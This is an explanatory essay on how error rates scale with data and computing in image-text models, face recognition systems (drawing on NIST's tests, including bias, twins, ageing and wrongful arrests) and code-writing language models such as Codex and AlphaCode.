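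Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained open versions of both on the same 1.4 billion pairs and fitted Zhai's formula to each. Their constants give these ImageNet errors:

| Computing in forward passes | openCLIP | openMaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 1e17 FLOP | 87% | 92% |
| 1e19 FLOP | 42% | 45% |
| 1e21 FLOP | 22% | 20% |
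| 1e23 FLOP (extrapolated) | 15% | 12% |
| Fitted floor | 11.1% | 7.6% |

Including the backward passes would roughly triple the computing figures. The curves cross between 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP, so a developer who compared the methods only in small runs would choose the one that does worse at large scale. The crossing point stayed about the same when Nezhurina and colleagues changed the training data.

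They also tested whether the floor, c, improves predictions by fitting the formula to the smaller runs, with and without c, and predicting the larger ones. The typical prediction error for openMaMMUT was 0.8 percentage points with the floor and 2.0 without it, and for openCLIP it was 1.3 with and 1.6 without. Both versions included d, so the test supports the flattening at high compute but didn't check the flattening at low compute. Without the floor, the formula overestimated accuracy. It predicted 82.5% for the largest openMaMMUT model in the test, which reached 79.4%.

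A later prediction was too high because the training data were limited. The formula gave 82.0% for an openMaMMUT trained on 12.8 billion pairs, but the system reached 80.3%. The formula assumes that every pair is new, while the system went through its 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. With equal computing, both methods did better with DFN, a differently filtered collection of similar size, than with either of the other two collections tested.

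### When fewer pictures work better

Training on a larger number of different pictures doesn't always help. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn from pictures without labels or captions. In self-distillation, a student network receives an altered view of a picture, perhaps cropped or with its colours changed, and learns to match a teacher network's output for another view of the same picture. The teacher also changes during training. The team kept the total number of picture presentations fixed and varied the number of different pictures.

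Their clearest case was a collection of 51 million satellite pictures. Each network was shown 200 million pictures in total, counting repeats. A network trained on a random 1.5% of the collection was shown each picture about 270 times and averaged 92.2% on satellite-image tests. A network trained on the full collection was shown each picture about four times and averaged 89.1%. The smaller set gave better results at three network sizes, but its advantage fell from 3.1 points to 0.8 when the team tested the networks with a different kind of classifier.

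The result was the opposite on ImageNet, where removing half of the pictures lowered the score by 4.65 points at 100 million presentations, although it had raised the score by almost a point at 20 million. Satellite pictures often show the same places, while ImageNet's variety of objects is hard to replace. Variety can also matter more than quantity. Networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures averaged 67.4% on 24 recognition tasks, compared with about 60% for networks trained on nearly 15 million web photographs.

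Barseghyan and colleagues proposed a formula that combines the number of different pictures with the number of repeats. It fit ImageNet runs of up to 50 million presentations better than three older formulas, with an average error of 0.8 points. But when predicting longer ImageNet runs, it was off by 9.5 points, while a formula that used only the number of presentations was off by 5.1. The new formula predicted longer runs best for three of the seven collections, so it is too unreliable for choosing how much data to collect. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, because the team trained each network only once.

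### A limit of the test or of the machine

A perfect recogniser would still score below 100% on ImageNet, because some labels are mistakes, some categories overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and some pictures show several objects, such as a desk with a computer, a mug and a lamp, but have only one official label. If 6% of test pictures have a label that a careful person wouldn't choose, a perfect recogniser scores 94%, and a system can do better only by learning the labellers' habits.

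Researchers have made new versions of the test to find out how much of the remaining error is of this kind. In ReaL, people reassessed the labels of the original test pictures and allowed several correct answers. ImageNet-v2 has new pictures, which its makers collected in much the same way as the old ones. ObjectNet has ordinary objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Zhai and colleagues compared several networks on these tests:

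| Network | Original | ReaL | ImageNet-v2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | 87.5% | 90.5% | not given | 58.7% |
| ViT-H | 88.6% | 90.7% | not given | not given |
| Noisy Student | 88.3% | not given | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| ViT-G (Zhai's largest) | 90.5% | 90.8% | 83.3% | 70.5% |

From BiT-L to ViT-G, accuracy rose 2.9 points with the original labels but only 0.3 points with the reassessed ones, so most of the apparent progress was probably a better match to the original labellers' choices. On ObjectNet, ViT-G scored almost 12 points higher than BiT-L. The networks were still getting much better at recognising objects in odd positions, even though the original test had nearly stopped measuring improvement.

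The drop in accuracy on new pictures is mostly due to the machine's limits. ViT-G's error rises from 9.6% on the original pictures to 16.7% on ImageNet-v2 and 29.5% on ObjectNet. The new pictures may be somewhat harder to label, but that is unlikely to explain a tripling of the error. An early version of CLIP, without any further training on ImageNet, had a lower error than ViT-G on ObjectNet, at 27.7%, so training for one test can somewhat reduce performance on others.

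Nezhurina and colleagues fitted error floors of 11.1% for openCLIP and 7.6% for openMaMMUT on the same pictures, so these floors also can't both be properties of the test. ViT-G's error was already below the openCLIP floor. When the team trained with adjustments of constant size instead of gradually smaller ones, the fitted floors rose to 12.1% and 19.8%. A floor from a scaling law is an estimate for one method and training procedure, and a better method can go below it.

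Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, removed label noise. He trained a small teacher network on half of a picture collection, had it label the other half, and trained student networks on those labels. A perfect score was possible, because the teacher's answers were correct by definition and the larger students could have copied the teacher exactly. The students' error still levelled off before they reached the teacher's size. Rosenfeld concluded that most of the error in such networks is in excess of the lowest possible error. His pictures were small and had only ten categories, but the experiment is good evidence that error can level off before a task has reached its limit.

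### What lower error costs

In 2020 Thompson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much computing is needed to reduce error. They collected 1,058 papers on several tasks. For ImageNet, they plotted the networks' error against computing on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. The slope was −0.11, so the computing needed is proportional to (1 ÷ error) raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.11, or about 9. Halving the error would therefore take about 512 (2^9) times as much computing. The 95% confidence interval for the power is 7 to 13.9, which gives a range of 128 to about 15,000 times.

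They had expected a power of at least 4 from theory. In statistics, a typical error shrinks at best as 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, and training computing is proportional to network size times the amount of data, halving the error takes 16 (2⁴) times the computing.

The measured power of 9 is for a single pass through the network. Thompson and colleagues also estimated the computing used for training from the number of processors, their speed and the running time, and got a power of about 14 for ImageNet. For finding objects in pictures it was around 50, which would mean 1e15 times the computing to halve the error and is too steep to be of use for forecasting far ahead. Computing explained 43% of the variation in the ImageNet results, and publication date another 12%. Three years of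 better methods improved results about as much as ten times the computing.

They concluded that progress along the same lines was quickly becoming unaffordable. The Noisy Student network of 2019, which had an error of 11.7%, took about 1,000 of Google's TPU v3 chips six days to train. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this costs $288,000. Cutting the error to 5% would take 2,100 times as much computing if the computing needed rises with the ninth power of the ratio of old error to new, and 148,000 times as much if it rises with the fourteenth. At the same price, the training would cost roughly $600 million in the first case and $43 billion in the second.

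ViT-G offers a partial check, because it reached 9.55% about a year and a half later. One forward pass takes 9.65e11 FLOP per picture, training takes three times that, and the network processed about 20.5 billion pictures, counting repeats:

3 × 9.65e11 × 20.5 billion ≈ 5.9e22 FLOP

At 40% of a TPU v3's peak of about 1.23e14 FLOP per second, training ViT-G takes 14,000 chip-days and costs around $670,000 at the assumed price. That is about 2.3 times the chip time used for Noisy Student. Under the fourteenth-power rule, this drop in error should take 17 times as much, and under the ninth-power rule, 6 times. These figures fall to about 5 and 2 after allowing for a year and a half of improvement in methods at the team's own rate.

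Lower error thus took less computing than the steeper line implied, and about as much as the other line implied. But the chip time doesn't include the work behind ViT-G's collection of 3 billion pictures, ten times as many as Noisy Student's, and a drop from 11.7% to 9.55% is too small to establish how much computing 5% would take. The straight line also has no lower limit. If more than 5% of the original labels are wrong or arbitrary, better recognition can't get the error down to 5%, however much computing it uses, and a lower score would mean little anyway.

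### What image-text models still get wrong

The models that Nezhurina and colleagues compared in 2025 still did worse on new pictures. SigLIP 2, a Google model trained on 40 billion image-text pairs (counting repeats), got 17.7% of the original ImageNet pictures wrong and 23.3% of the new ones in ImageNet-v2. OpenAI's original CLIP made more errors on both sets, but had the same gap of 5.7 points. More training and better methods had lowered both error rates without narrowing the gap.

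Matching a picture to a full sentence is harder than naming an object. On a widely used set of captioned photographs, SigLIP 2 had to find the photograph that belonged to a given caption. For 23% of captions, its five best guesses did not include the right one. Some captions fit several photographs equally well, so part of this error is again due to the test.

The largest errors came when a system had to mark where things are. In segmentation, the system labels every point in the picture, and testers measure how well each labelled region overlaps with the true one, with 100% for a perfect match. Nezhurina and colleagues trained their networks further for this task and fitted the same formula, which gave error floors of 47% for openCLIP and 50% for openMaMMUT. Thin or distant objects almost disappear in the 224 × 224 pixel pictures they used, so sharper pictures might well lower these floors.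 Doubling the width and height would give the network four times as many patches to process and require at least four times the computing for each picture.

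## Recognising people

An ImageNet network chooses from a fixed list of 1,000 categories and is trained on many examples of each. A face recognition system has to recognise people who weren't in its training data, often from a single photograph each. A passport office can't retrain a network for every new applicant, so developers train a network to describe any face, and the system compares the descriptions.

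### From a photograph to a decision

Patrick Grother tests face recognition software at NIST, the US standards institute. The procedure, as Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, outlines it, has four main steps:

1. Software finds the face in the picture and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions.
2. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, known as a template or embedding.
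3. The software compares this list with the list from another photograph and computes a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

Real templates usually contain a hundred numbers or more, but three are enough to show the comparison. Suppose two photographs of Anna give (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), while a photograph of Beth gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). One common score multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products:

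Anna's two photographs: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

Anna's first photograph and Beth's: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

A threshold of 0.7 gives the right answer both times. The system's owner chooses the threshold. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine pairs, such as two pictures of Anna in very different light.

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how often photographs of two different people score as high. Grother tried several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. With one algorithm from 2014, 48% of pairs of different people would score at least as high as the Lennon photographs, and with another from that year, 0.2% would. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high, so these algorithms could confidently match the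 photographs.

### Checking one identity or searching a gallery

In verification, a person claims an identity and the system makes one comparison, for example between a traveller's face and the photograph in a passport. In identification, the system searches a gallery, a collection of photographs of known people, to find out who somebody is. Each task has two kinds of error:

| Task | Missing the right person | Accepting the wrong person |
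|---|---|---|
| Verification | False non-match rate: share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold | False match rate: share of different-person comparisons that reach the threshold |
| Search | False negative identification rate: share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them | False positive identification rate: share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody anyway |

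For searches, "miss rate" and "false alarm rate" are shorter names for the same two errors.

Searches come in two forms. A licensing office that checks thousands of applicants a day for duplicates sets a high threshold, so that most searches return nobody. A detective with one photograph from a crime scene usually sets no threshold and asks for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the 50 most similar faces, to examine by eye. The detective's system has a false alarm rate of 100% by design, because it always returns candidates, even when the right person isn't in the gallery.

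### More identities and larger networks

In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained a network at Facebook to name the person in each of 4.4 million photographs of about 4,000 people. They then removed the last layer, which held a score for each name, and used the numbers that fed into it as the template. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test with 6,000 pairs of photographs, DeepFace got 97.35% right, just below the human score of 97.5%.

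The team also trained the network on only a tenth of the photographs, and it misnamed 20.7% of new pictures of the same people. When trained on all the photographs, it misnamed 8.7%. These error rates correspond to a steepness b of about 0.37, close to the 0.31 that Hestness and colleagues measured for naming objects.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google to produce good templates directly. The training software picked two photographs of one person, A and A′, and one of somebody else, B. It then adjusted the parameters to satisfy

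distance(A, A′) + margin < distance(A, B)

so that photographs of one person ended up closer together than photographs of different people. FaceNet made about 22 mistakes on the 6,000 pairs, compared with about 159 for DeepFace. The team trained the same network on collections of different sizes and measured how many same-person pairs it missed at a false match rate of one in a thousand:

| Training photographs | Same-person pairs missed |
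|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 23.7% |
| 26 million | 14.9% |
| 52 million | 14.9% |
| 260 million | 13.8% |

The first tenfold increase in data cut misses by 37%, and the second cut them by only 7%. Each run lasted 700 hours, so runs on larger collections used no extra computing, which may partly explain why the second increase helped less.

More computing per photograph helped too. A network that used 20 million operations per photograph missed 48% of the pairs, one that used 220 million missed 18%, and one that used 1.6 billion missed 11%. Another network that used 1.6 billion operations did no better than the third, despite having almost 20 times as many parameters, so computing seems to have mattered more than the number of parameters.

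No collection as large as Google's was public until Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) released *WebFace260M*, with 260 million web photographs of 4 million people. Automatic cleaning removed mislabelled photographs and left 42 million of 2 million people. Training on the cleaned collection cut failures on a difficult test by 40%. Even a tenth of it gave better results than earlier public collections, so it seems that accurate labels mattered as well as size.

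### NIST's tests, 2013 to 2018

A test with 6,000 pairs can't measure an error that happens once in a million comparisons. NIST's tests are much larger. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) evaluated 127 algorithms, nearly all from companies, mainly on 26.6 million police portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers submit finished software and never see the photographs, so they can't train on the test.

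The team also repeated a search test from 2013 exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The table gives the miss rate of the best algorithm in each year:

| How the search counts as a success | October 2013 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person above a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

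Misses fell about 18-fold when a miss meant failing to rank the right person first, but only sixfold at the strict threshold, which allows a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches. Between 2010 and 2013, the leading developer reduced its misses by about 30%. Grother and colleagues attribute the larger gains since then to the switch from older methods to deep convolutional networks.

In a new gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.19% of searches when the gallery held every available photograph of each person, and in 0.45% when it held only the most recent one. By November 2018, another algorithm had reduced the 0.19% error rate to 0.14%, according to NIST (2019).

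The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report, on a smaller gallery, was 0.038%, or 58 misses in about 154,500 searches. NIST examined the remaining misses and found people who had aged or been injured, a second face printed on a T-shirt, side views, pictures of objects, and clerical errors in the names. Some of these are faults in the test, which also account for part of the measured error on ImageNet. With one recent photograph per person, removing the known faults lowered one algorithm's miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of its apparent misses were not recognition errors.

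These results cover only the best products. In some 2018 tests, other developers' algorithms missed more than half the people they should have found.

NIST tests finished software, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of faster chips from that of better methods or more photographs. They do show that the software needs little computing to run. In 2018 a single processor core took between 50 milliseconds and a second to make a template, and the more accurate algorithms searched a million templates in 4 to 500 milliseconds. The best algorithm's templates took up 1,024 bytes each, so 12 million would fit in about 12 gigabytes, less memory than the RTX 5080 graphics card has. Training these networks required graphics chips, but they can run without them. Cheaper chips can still lower the cost of mass searches, but they won't make a finished network more accurate.

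### Where progress has slowed

Verification improved very quickly at first. Klare (2022), in *The Pros and Cons of Face Recognition*, estimated that misses at a false match rate of one in a million had fallen about 50-fold in five years, halving roughly every 11 months. Brendan Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, but he based the estimate on NIST's measurements.

Progress has since become uneven. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, compared the ten best algorithms in NIST's verification table from the previous three years with the ten best older ones:

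| Kind of photograph | Reduction in error over about three years |
|---|---|
| Police portraits | Almost none |
| Visa and border photographs | About 1.5-fold |
| Border kiosk photographs | About 1.3-fold |
| Heads turned more than 45 degrees | More than 3-fold |

Klare asked whether the leading algorithms all fail on the same few portraits, and whether those portraits are mislabelled. This is plausible, since NIST had already found clerical errors. He also noted that errors in large searches were still falling, so the verification test may have become too easy.

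The newest published error rate for searches is from July 2024. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from NEC, at one false alarm per 1,000 searches. That is 11 times lower than the best strict-threshold result from 2018 in the gallery of 1.6 million, and about 70 times lower than the best in the harder gallery of 12 million. The amount of progress depends on which gallery is the right comparison. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced that it had cut its errors in NIST's visa and border searches by more than 40% since 2025. The company published no error rates, so this is only a hint that searches are still improving.

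### Searching 12 million faces

A false match rate of one in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone but far too high for searching a large gallery. A search compares one face with everybody in the gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is f and the gallery contains N people,

expected false matches per search = N × f = 12 million × 1 in a million = 12

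The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which here is above 99.999%. To get a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 searches, the owner has to raise the threshold until f is about 0.001 ÷ N:

| People in the gallery | False matches per search at one in a million | False match rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 12 million | 12 | 1 in 12 billion |

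The calculation assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match. Twins and relatives make the real figures worse.

The higher threshold also rejects genuine matches. In 2018, with one recent photograph per person in the gallery of 12 million, Microsoft's algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When it also had to keep false alarms to one in 1,000, it missed 15.8%. The best algorithm under this rule missed 10.7%. In most of the extra misses, the software had ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to tell them apart from a lookalike.

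If a human examines the candidates and no threshold applies, a larger gallery does much less damage. The right person usually scores well above all the strangers, so adding more strangers matters only when the genuine score is weak. Grother and colleagues found that misses in first place grew roughly as

miss rate = a × N^b

with b between 0.06 and 0.17 for the algorithms they describe. A gallery ten times as large therefore raised the miss rate by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.5. Microsoft's miss rate went from 0.27% with 640,000 people to 0.45% with 12 million. If the same curve held for 1.2 billion people, it would reach about 1%.

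The two findings are consistent because they concern different searches. A dozen lookalikes in the gallery do little harm if the right person is also there and scores higher, but they are all the search can return if that person is absent.

This matters most for cameras in public places. Suppose 100,000 people a day walk past a camera that compares them with a watchlist of 10,000, at a false match rate of one in a million:

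100,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1 million = 1,000 false alarms a day

If five wanted people walk past and the system recognises them all, only about one alarm in 200 is correct. A false match rate of one in 100 million would cut false alarms to ten a day, but the system would miss more wanted people, especially in poor light or when they look away.

### Twins, ageing and children

Grother says face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the gallery holds a sufficiently recent photograph of the person, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even under these conditions he makes exceptions, including for twins.

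In 2018 Grother and colleagues put one twin in a gallery of 640,000 people and searched for the other. The correct result was no match. For identical twins, five leading algorithms wrongly returned the other twin in at least 99% of searches. For fraternal twins, they did so in about two-thirds of searches, and avoided the mistake mainly when the twins were of different sexes. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population and fraternal twins another 2.4%, so a national gallery of faces would contain millions of twins.

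More computing may not help tell identical twins apart, because a photograph may not show enough detail. Sharper pictures could reveal moles or small scars, but Klare suspects that algorithms may never solve the problem. He recommends using other records, such as a note in the database that a person has a twin.

Ageing is a more gradual problem. For 3.1 million adults, Grother and colleagues put the earliest photograph in the gallery and searched with later ones, without a threshold. The miss rates for first place grew at very different speeds:

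| Algorithm (2018) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-4 | 0.32% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Yitu-2 | 0.66% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Megvii-0 | 0.94% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| RankOne-2 | 2.12% | 7.1% | 15.4% |

Yitu's and Megvii's algorithms were similarly accurate when photographs were two years old but differed widely when they were 18 years old, so an algorithm can be good at recent photographs without being good at old ones. One likely reason is that some developers had more training photographs of the same people taken many years apart. Nobody outside the companies can check this, since they don't disclose their training data. Better software has made ageing less of a problem, but the surest remedy is to replace the photograph every few years, as with passports.

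Children's faces change faster than adults' faces. In searches of 1.6 million border photographs, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Recognition worked best for people who were between 30 and 60 when first photographed. Grother found that some algorithms did much better than others with teenagers, so the error can still fall. However, a child's photograph doesn't fully determine what the adult will look like, so some of the error will probably remain.

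Injuries can also hide the features that a network uses. If a face is bruised or bandaged, a fingerprint or a later photograph is likely to help more than a larger network.

### Difficult and distant photographs

Better networks and more varied pictures have brought the clearest improvement in handling head position. In 2018 a few algorithms could match side views to frontal portraits about as accurately as the best algorithms of 2010 had matched two frontal portraits. By 2025, according to Klare, several algorithms ranked the right person first in about 95% of searches that used a side view to find someone among 1.6 million people. Early researchers trained convolutional networks for face recognition on many different pictures of each person so that the networks would learn to ignore pose, lighting and expression.

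In 2026, Grother used ten algorithms to search for himself in a gallery of 12 million other people, to which he had added a 2004 portrait of himself. They found him and gave high scores to several difficult pictures, including one with his head turned 90 degrees. A few other pictures gave a weak match or none. Photographs of one man can't establish an error rate, but these results match the trend in the large tests.

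A very small image is harder to deal with because the missing detail can't be recovered from it. Low resolution causes false matches as well as misses. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score with a picture of a different person. The network still produces a full list of numbers from a blurred face, and the lists from two blurred faces may be alike mainly because both are blurred. Grother advises keeping such pictures out of the system. A better camera or a second photograph can therefore improve accuracy more than a faster processor can.

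When people are too far away for a clear view of the face, researchers try to recognise them by combining the face with body shape and gait (how they walk). Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, describes such systems from BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. He reports that one team ranked highly in NIST's evaluation but gives no error rates, so it is unclear how reliable these systems are.

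### Unequal errors between groups

A single threshold can give very different false match rates for different groups. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* reports that in 2019 the agency tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people and found differences between groups in most of the algorithms.

Grother's 2026 slides include a recent example from verification. At a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons, one algorithm wrongly matched different men aged 20 to 35 at these rates:

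| Both men born in | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Kenya | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for men born in Ghana is about 15 times the rate for men born in Poland. In one example, a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 500 searches gave one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for East European men. The system's owner could raise the threshold until the false alarm rate was acceptable for the worst-affected group, but the system would then miss more people in every group.

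Training data probably cause much of the difference. NIST's 2019 study found that some algorithms from Asian developers did not have the usual gap between East Asian and white faces, presumably because those developers had trained on more East Asian faces. More varied data therefore seem able to reduce this error, while more computing on the same unbalanced photographs might not. Grother (2024) listed false positives across groups as a problem many developers had yet to solve.

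### From a match to an arrest

Police investigations mostly use searches without a threshold, which return candidates even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. In that case every candidate is innocent, and the human reviewer has to reject them all. A larger gallery makes this harder, since the closest lookalike among 12 million strangers will usually resemble the culprit more than the closest among 10,000. The reviewer is also a weak safeguard. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained or in a hurry.

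The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026 that involved a face recognition error. This count can't be turned into an error rate without the total number of searches. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented the bad match, but the police already had the evidence to reject it.

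The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Bad matches led staff to confront customers and, in one case, to search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, noting that false positives were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Because very few pharmacy customers are on a watchlist, even a fairly accurate system would have produced mostly false alarms.

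## Writing programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and a single wrong character can stop the program from working. But a computer can run and test the program within seconds. Developers can therefore use extra computing for larger training runs, more attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checkers.

### Training on code

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) created Codex by further training models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short problems that they wrote by hand, each with a description of a function and several tests. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. A Codex with 300 million parameters did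 about as well as GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data was only 8% code, so a better choice of data made up for a roughly 20-fold difference in model size.

Two 2025 studies measured scaling laws for code. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on a company's private code. They then tested their fitted formulas with three larger runs that used roughly equal amounts of computing, about 5e21 FLOP each:

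| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The usual advice for ordinary text, 20 training tokens per parameter, was not the best ratio for code. The differences in loss are only 1 to 2%, and each row is a single run, but the formulas had predicted that a ratio near 150 would give the lowest loss. Luo and colleagues suggest that code is repetitive, so a model has to read a great deal of it to find anything new.

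The best ratio of tokens to parameters also rises with computing. In Hoffmann's type of formula, the fitted exponents for code are 0.49 for model size and 0.30 for data, so ten times the computing raises the best ratio by a factor of about 1.7. Even if the ratio stayed at 150, a training run the size of Grok 4's on code alone would need about 112 trillion tokens, while the public collection that Luo and colleagues started from has 1.2 trillion. Developers train their largest models on text and code together, so they need less code than that, but they are likely to run short of code before prose.

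Ordinary text is a poor substitute for code as training data. Luo and colleagues found that replacing part of the code with text improved small models that had little code to learn from, but at 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave the lowest loss at every ratio they compared.

Adding a second programming language to the training data can help a model more than repeating the first. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1,000 experiments with seven languages. Adding C# to a collection of Java lowered the loss on Java by about a fifth compared with training on the same Java twice. The two languages have similar structures, so a model can apply much of what it learns from one to the other. However, mixing most other languages with Python slightly raised the loss on Python. Performance on Python also improved the most with larger models and more data, while performance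 on Rust, which has much stricter rules, levelled off sooner.

It is unclear how far the loss on code can fall. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas that both match the measurements well, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82%. One has a floor of 0.22, which would make about 86% of the lowest loss in the table irreducible, while the other has a floor of zero and so no irreducible loss.

Loss is also an unreliable guide to whether programs work. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that loss was a poor proxy for the share of problems its models solved. A program can be right even if every line differs from the expected text, and one wrong character can make it fail.

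### A hundred attempts at the same problem

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 2% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer with cheap chips could apparently turn a nearly useless model into a good one without further training.

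Real gains are much smaller. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists the HumanEval results for Codex models of several sizes, which the table compares with the formula:

| Codex model | One attempt | 10 attempts: formula | 10 attempts: measured | 100 attempts: formula | 100 attempts: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million parameters | 2.0% | 18% | 3.6% | 87% | 8.6% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 76% | 20.4% | over 99.9% | 36.3% |
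| 12 billion | 28.8% | 97% | 46.8% | over 99.9% | 72.3% |

The formula is correct for a single problem, but 2% is an average over 164 problems of very different difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three examples, which the largest Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In a hundred attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two but have only a 39% chance of solving the third. The expected share solved is therefore about 80%, whereas applying the formula to the average of the three probabilities gives almost 100%.

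Success on one problem doesn't make up for failures on another. If a model solves half of the problems 4% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 2%, but a hundred attempts at each problem solve only 49% of them. For a user who doesn't know which kind of problem this is, each failure makes it more likely that the next attempt will fail too. In that sense the attempts are dependent, even if the software draws each one separately.

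*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the shape of the resulting curve. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a benchmark, the failure rate falls more slowly, as a power law, because the remaining problems mostly have tiny success rates. For example, if the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^0.3, ten times as many attempts will only halve the number left unsolved.

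Developers can make attempts more varied by raising the temperature, which makes the model sample less probable tokens more often. For the 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The higher temperature makes a typical attempt worse but makes a set of a hundred more likely to include a solution.

Larger training runs help more when the model has more attempts. In the school mathematics experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, ten times the training computing divided the part of −ln(success rate) above the floor by about 1.3 with one attempt and by about 2.4 with 10,000 attempts, at which point the floor had disappeared. Nobody has shown that the same figures hold for programs, but a similar effect is plausible, since extra attempts can find the answer once a larger model raises the success rate from zero to just one in a thousand.

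### AlphaCode and SWE-bench Lite

AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, was built for competitive programming, in which contestants read a problem of several paragraphs and write a complete program that must pass hidden tests. Li and colleagues generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem's description, which removed more than 99%. They grouped the rest by the programs' behavior on further inputs and submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. Grouping helps because correct programs behave alike and tend to end up in the same group, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

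| Programs generated per problem | Problems solved with ten submissions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

Using a thousand times as much computing for inference raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues note that the computing required quickly becomes prohibitive, and that better models gain more from each tenfold increase in computing. They also changed the network's design so that each chip could produce almost 13 times as many programs per second with about the same success rate. Using 13 times as many chips would have had the same effect, but this gain came from better methods rather than more hardware.

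In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and requests from GitHub projects. The model has to edit an existing codebase, and the project's tests decide whether the change works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per problem by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

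More attempts do not help a model that is too weak. Brown and colleagues gave a family of older models 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem, and none of the models solved any of the problems.

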